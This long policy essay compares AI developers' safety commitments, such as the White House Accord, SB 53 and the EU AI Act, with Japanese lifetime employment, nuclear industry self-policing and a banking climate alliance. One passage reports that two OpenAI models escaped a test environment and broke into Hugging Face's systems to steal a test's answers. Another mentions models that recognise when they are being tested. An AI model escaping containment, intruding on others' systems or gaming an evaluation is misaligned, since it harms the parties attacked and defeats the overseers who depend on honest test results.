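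Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits this theory but is weak evidence for it, because the company gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added provisions about rivals before California passed the law. SB 53 also makes it harder to retreat quietly, because a large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. A strong promise still helps a company recruit people who care about safety.

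A rule that sets the standard doesn't have this side effect, since a company can't reduce its duty by promising less. Examples include New York's abandoned ban, the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Japanese courts' criteria for dismissals. But such rules are harder to write because someone outside the company must decide how much risk is too much.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a three-part test of accountability that can be used to compare these instruments. The test requires that outsiders can see what an organization does, that a competent body can make it explain itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The paper rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on this test, because the agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can withdraw authorization afterwards.

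SB 53 gives outsiders information and lets a court impose a modest penalty, but developers don't have to satisfy an expert body before releasing a model. The EU comes closer to that kind of oversight, since the AI Office can question a developer and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. The accord may give a company's own board better information, but it includes no promise to publish any of it. Even a strong regulator would have to deal with models that can recognize when they are being tested, a problem the FDA mostly doesn't face.

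### What Washington has already stopped

Even without an AI safety law, the US government has held back models. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after finding that it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

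The companies did not choose these delays, so a less-restrained competitor under the same government could not count on avoiding them. But the administration published few rules for its decisions. In September a coalition asked it to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own. Without published criteria, developers can't plan for the reviews and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating every company equally.

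### Why rivals may be afraid to agree

The repeated game that explains how two developers could keep to a costly limit is also the standard model of a cartel. In a cartel, each firm sells less than it could because the others do the same, and they all watch for cheating. An agreement between AI developers to slow down could work in much the same way, so it might be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them, and judge other agreements by weighing their benefits and harms. Good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Private plaintiffs who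 win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how these rules might apply to AI developers. Joint testing looks relatively low-risk under them, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025 by evaluating each other's models. A joint pause is much riskier because it limits output. A developer could show rivals its training plans to prove it was keeping to a limit, but competitors generally shouldn't exchange such plans. Having an independent evaluator review the plans confidentially would reduce the legal risk.

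Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter developers from cooperating, even if they would win. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognized the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what AI companies could legally do together on safety.

The paper proposes that Congress pass a law modeled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators issue guidance using powers they already have. US law has examples of both approaches. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, research ventures that notify the government pay actual rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must weigh the ventures' benefits. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to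 challenge a plan.

A safe harbor, which legally protects conduct that meets set conditions, could also protect a real cartel. Large developers that agreed to slow down might raise prices, or set a "safety standard" that only they could afford to meet. Felstead wants to protect cooperation without giving up the core of competition law, so any exemption would have to be narrow. It would also only remove a legal obstacle, and the model by Choi and colleagues suggests that firms would still break the agreement if being first were worth enough.

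### Putting a price on catastrophe

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for risks that it would otherwise leave to the public. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so its average loss is $50 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the company $25 million a year and society $500 million. If the measure cost $60 million a year, the company would have no financial reason to adopt it.

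Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout, $200 million a year. If the insurer can check that the company has adopted the measure, it can halve the premium. The company then saves $100 million a year on insurance alone, which gives it a reason to adopt the measure.

If the insurer can't check how careful a company is, the premium stays the same and the incentive to be careful disappears. Insurance can also make things worse, because a company that would have paid for a $40 billion accident itself now pays nothing, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers can reduce harm only when their monitoring outweighs moral hazard, and describes cases in which they failed. Some charged too little for risk to win customers, and others encouraged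 policyholders to take safety measures that were only for show.

The article therefore argues against a broad insurance mandate covering everyday AI accidents, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give developers some reason to avoid them. It proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophes, ideally met through a mutual, a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. A single insurer would not have to undercut competitors. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, rivals would also have a financial reason to monitor one another. Under the proposal, a company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the company.

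There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so the article looks at how insurers priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. Its author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could benefit from more demand for insurance, though the company did not fund the research. Even well-priced insurance can only partly compensate for a ruined city, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. A company that can afford the premium may also release a risky model anyway, so an insurance mandate can't replace a rule against the worst risks.

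### A request for help from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

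The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Some of the researchers also worried that AI systems would soon design their successors faster than people could check them.

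The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which it said the world lacks. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself. They asked for government help because a neutral body could check that every company was slowing down at the same time.

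Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which makes it easier to sign but harder to act on. The statement shows that support for the idea reaches beyond one company's leadership, but not how many signers would accept a delay that reduced the value of their shares.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. If they are right, building the missing tools would mainly take political will and engineering effort.

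### An international compact

Governments have issued joint statements on AI safety since 2023, when 28 signatories backed Britain's Bletchley Declaration. Later statements have not become steadily stricter. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that leave room for innovation, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. At the summit that produced it, the US delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) acknowledged that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone.

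Britain plans to seek something more specific. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain will ask others for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

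An effective shared limit on the pace of AI development would need both the United States and China, and the G20 includes both. But in 2026 all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed framework that favors light regulation by sector and advises against creating new regulators. A compact on disclosure and independent checks could fit within that framework, but a shared limit on pace would be much harder to fit.

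### The case against binding rules

Opponents of regulation fear that it would let China take the lead. Trump told reporters on the day of the accord that the AI race would have no "second place" and promised never to "stifle" the technology. David Sacks wrote in mid-2026 that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

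How much a rule would shrink the US lead over China depends on the rule. Suppose US developers are six months ahead and both countries improve their models at the same speed. A compulsory three-month test before each release would cut the lead in released models to three months, and the lead would stay there as long as developers kept training new models during the tests. A rule that made US progress 25% slower would shrink the lead by three months a year and eliminate it in two years. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes staff time but hardly delays anything. The China argument is therefore strong against a lasting slowdown by one country, weaker against testing, and very weak against laws like SB 53.

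Governments may also regulate before they understand the risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The current laws, for example, set thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model, but Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training, including by letting them use more computing power to work out each answer. A model below the threshold could therefore become more dangerous than one above it.

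This is more a reason to let a regulator update its thresholds, as the EU has done, than a reason to have none. Voluntary policies can also go wrong early, and only the company that wrote them can correct them. But a company can do so in a week, while changing a law may take years.

### Who is outside all of this?

Chinese developers did not sign the accord. On paper, the EU AI Act covers any that offer a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, and SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so it could cover a division of a large Chinese company. But California's attorney general would struggle to obtain documents or collect a fine in China. A Chinese start-up with modest revenue and no European customers could fall outside all four instruments. China regulates its own public AI services, but largely to control their content. In September 2026 it also agreed with the United States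 on a channel for handling AI incidents, but this doesn't limit what either country's companies build.

American coverage has gaps too. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model without earning $500 million a year. SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents but not to publish a safety framework. If it used the model only internally, the EU's duties would generally not apply, because they depend on putting a model on the European market.

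Safety rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The EU exempts these models from some paperwork but not from its duties on systemic risk, and SB 53 applies to their developers if they are large enough. But once people have downloaded the weights, no regulator can recall every copy, and users can remove the safeguards. This problem affects models close to the frontier, because the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the leading American ones.

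A developer outside these rules can also weaken the promises of companies bound by them, because a rival that American and European regulators cannot reach could trigger a provision like OpenAI's.

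## Where does the comparison with Japan fail?

Workers with lifetime employment could hurt a firm that broke its promise, and outsiders could count the jobs it cut. AI safety commitments mostly protect people who can neither punish a developer for breaking them nor check whether it has, so they are probably harder to sustain than the Japanese record suggests. But there are far fewer AI developers than there were large Japanese firms, and outsiders could in principle track the chips that developers depend on. Two other voluntary regimes, among American nuclear operators and among the world's banks, help show which of these differences matter.

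### Who can punish a breach

Japanese workers could put pressure on their employers by striking, working less hard or withholding what they knew. Someone who might die in an engineered epidemic can't put pressure on an AI developer in these ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks. They also ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between late 2025 and late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. This estimate is based on expert opinion, not on a record of accidents.

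The public can still punish an industry after an accident. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers share a reputation in the same way, and that the public is already pessimistic about AI. Each developer therefore has some reason to care how its rivals behave.

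That reason may be too weak. Suppose five developers would equally split the $500 billion cost of a major accident, and one of them can save $3 billion by skipping a precaution, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. This adds $5 billion to the industry's expected loss but only $1 billion to the firm's own, so the firm skips the precaution. It would take the precaution only if it expected to bear at least 60% of the damage.

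### Counting jobs and checking tests

Researchers could measure Japanese job cuts from company headcounts even when managers described the cuts vaguely, but an AI developer can weaken a safety test without changing its published description of the test.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A thorough test would detect that ability 90% of the time, and a hurried one half the time. If either test finds nothing, the developer can truthfully report that it tested the model and found nothing. But the remaining chance that the model is dangerous would be about 2% after the thorough test and about 11% after the hurried one.

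Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organization that tests AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable in light of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also relied partly on the company's answers to a checklist for reassurance that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

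The contrast with Japan is smaller than it first appears. When managers there pressured employees into resigning, official statistics counted those employees as having left voluntarily. AI developers also publish their promises, so the only difficulty is checking whether they keep them.

### Months instead of decades

The Japanese bargain took about two decades to settle, whereas AI developers are trying to establish a norm while the technology they are limiting changes within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. At that rate, a safety rule that took two years to negotiate would apply to models that could handle tasks about 100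 times as long as when the talks began.

Testing also becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses tests that could show a model lacks a dangerous ability. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to measure how long they take a human, would require more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. If the tasks had to be ten times as long a year later, the same exercise would take 32,000 hours, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

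The pace of AI progress is itself disputed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that estimates based on METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If he is right, rules based on real work would stay current for longer.

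Speed can even help firms keep a promise. In the two-firm game, a firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.4 undercut its rival because the punishment came too late to deter it. If the firms could respond to each other every three months, the same firm would have a discount factor of about 0.8 per round, above the threshold of 0.5, and would keep its promise. This works only if the rival notices the breach within three months and no single release gives its maker a permanent lead.

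### What can a developer cut first?

Large Japanese firms could reduce overtime, bonuses, hiring and temporary staff before they dismissed regular employees. An AI developer's main cost is computing power, much of it under contract for years ahead, so it has less spending it can cut during a pause.

Anthropic has one possible buffer, the computing power it rents at short notice, which made up about 29% of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. It could let these rentals lapse first, much as Japanese firms let temporary workers go. But if some of that capacity serves paying customers, Anthropic would lose revenue as well as cut costs. A paused developer could also rent out its idle chips, but the most likely customers would include its less restrained competitors.

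Selling a risky model only to vetted customers may be a better buffer, because some income continues. A developer could also use the delay for safety research, or move chips from training to serving existing products. These measures could make a pause of several months affordable, but none would replace the income from a model that the company never released.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An employer that breaks a promise of lifetime employment can repair the harm more easily than an AI developer that abandons safety restraint. Pioneer withdrew its ultimatum to 35 managers within weeks, and Japanese courts can order an employer to pay lost wages. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse an epidemic that a model helped cause.

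AI developers' safety promises need to be more reliable than promises of lifetime employment, because a single breach could cause an irreversible disaster. If large firms kept their promise to 98% of employees, most people would call lifetime employment a success. But if there were a 2% chance each year that some developer's breach caused such a disaster, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 45%. In repeated games, players keep promises because they expect to be punished for breaking them, but punishment after such a disaster would come too late for the victims.

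Many AI failures can be repaired, however. Hugging Face stopped the OpenAI models that broke into its systems, and a large economy could recover from a $100 billion loss. Some broken job promises also do permanent damage, since a man dismissed in his fifties may never find comparable work. Irreversibility therefore weakens the comparison mainly for the worst AI risks, such as biological weapons or systems that escape human control. For these, companies and regulators have to learn from near misses, because waiting for a breach would be too dangerous.

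### Fewer firms and traceable chips

Ahmadjian and Robinson studied 1,638 Japanese companies, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. By the mid-1990s, Japanese managers could cut jobs without standing out because many other companies were doing the same. In a group of six, each company can watch all the others, so a developer that drops a promise attracts attention immediately, although that attention did not stop Anthropic from abandoning its pause commitment in February 2026.

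Developers also depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement on chips and a system for tracking them. Inspectors can count chips much as researchers counted employees, so a limit on chips would be easier to check than the quality of a safety test. But a count would not show how a developer used its chips. Some suppliers also own stakes in developers and profit from their growth.

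Public concern about AI also helps, because it gives politicians a reason to support restraint. It is likely to help most where voters can see what a company has done, but they don't see when a company weakens a safety test.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and by December American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold its members to standards above the legal minimum.

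The operators did not form an effective body to police themselves until after the accident, even though they already had liability insurance. A 1975 change in the law also made them share the cost of any very large accident, but they would pay only after it happened.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how it worked around 2010. Teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other plants, inspected each site every two years. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

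INPO also had outside support. The operators' mutual insurer charged top-rated sites lower premiums, and an operator that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. In the 1980s INPO inspectors found serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down, and several top executives lost their jobs after INPO criticized their recovery plan.

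Every company licensed to run an American commercial reactor has remained a member since 1979, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Members still share safety information, even though some now compete to sell electricity. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors it assessed for 2025 in the top category and none in the bottom three.

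Nobody can separate INPO's contribution to this record from the regulator's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an industry-funded organization can be impartial. INPO still shows that the public doesn't need to know about a breach, as long as someone who can punish it does. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the insurer has access to them.

The oil spill inquiry also found that some voluntary schemes without a strong regulator had failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The Commission's chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

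AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs at fixed sites, and their operators were not racing to replace one another's technology. The National Commission warned that trade secrets and fear of antitrust lawsuits could make an INPO for oil companies difficult, and both problems affect AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is still far from equivalent to INPO. But nuclear operators were also isolated from one another before 1979, and they overcame it.

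### The banks that left

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021, and its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) opened membership to all banks and emphasized guidance and learning from peers. A bank that refused a profitable oil loan gave up the income, and a less restrained competitor could make the loan instead.

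Members began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Six big American banks quit, followed by Canadian and Japanese lenders, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). In April 2025 the alliance gave members more flexibility over their climate targets, but it still closed on October 3 after a vote by its members.

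The banks' own promises lasted longer than the alliance. Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goals, but the other five big American banks still had theirs in March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports that three Singapore banks also continued with their plans. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, argues that banks had kept financing new fossil fuel projects all along. If so, the alliance's members had given up little income, and its collapse is weaker evidence about costly restraint than it first appeared.

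Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to stay than banks did. An accident at one plant could close the others, whereas a bank that financed an oil field did not put other banks' licenses at risk. The NRC also reinforced INPO, while the threat of antitrust lawsuits drove banks away. Safety often paid for itself at a nuclear plant, because a reactor that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity.

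AI developers share features with both groups. A disaster caused by one developer could damage them all, and customers value reliable products. But withholding a model costs money, as refusing a loan does, and a joint slowdown could bring antitrust lawsuits. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, we can't tell which factor was decisive.

### Should every promise last?

Critics of Japan's rigid labor market would not count the survival of lifetime employment as a success, since it kept some people in unsuitable jobs while temporary workers and young job seekers bore much of the burden. Devanney similarly complains that INPO is a monopoly "obsessed" with paperwork and has no reason to weigh the cost of safety against the benefit. He also argues that the big utilities that control INPO have little interest in welcoming new competitors.

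Japan's regular employees and INPO's member utilities had the power to defend the arrangements that protected them, and could keep them going even if outsiders bore too much of the burden. AI restraint protects people who have little power over the developers, while those who bear its burden have a great deal. A worthwhile AI promise may therefore not last long enough, whereas lifetime employment may have lasted longer than it should have.

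Whether an AI promise is worthwhile depends on what it delays. Suppose a three-month delay costs society $30 billion in lost benefits, such as medical research that starts later. If the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. A threshold that passes this test one year can fail it the next, after research shows that the danger was smaller than believed or that the safeguard doesn't work.

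A promise can last while its details change. INPO updated how it monitors plants in 2021 and issued two new standards in 2024, and its members stayed. Because members develop the standards together, an operator that finds a standard expensive can't lower it alone. An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, so outsiders have difficulty telling whether a change corrects a mistake or saves the company money.
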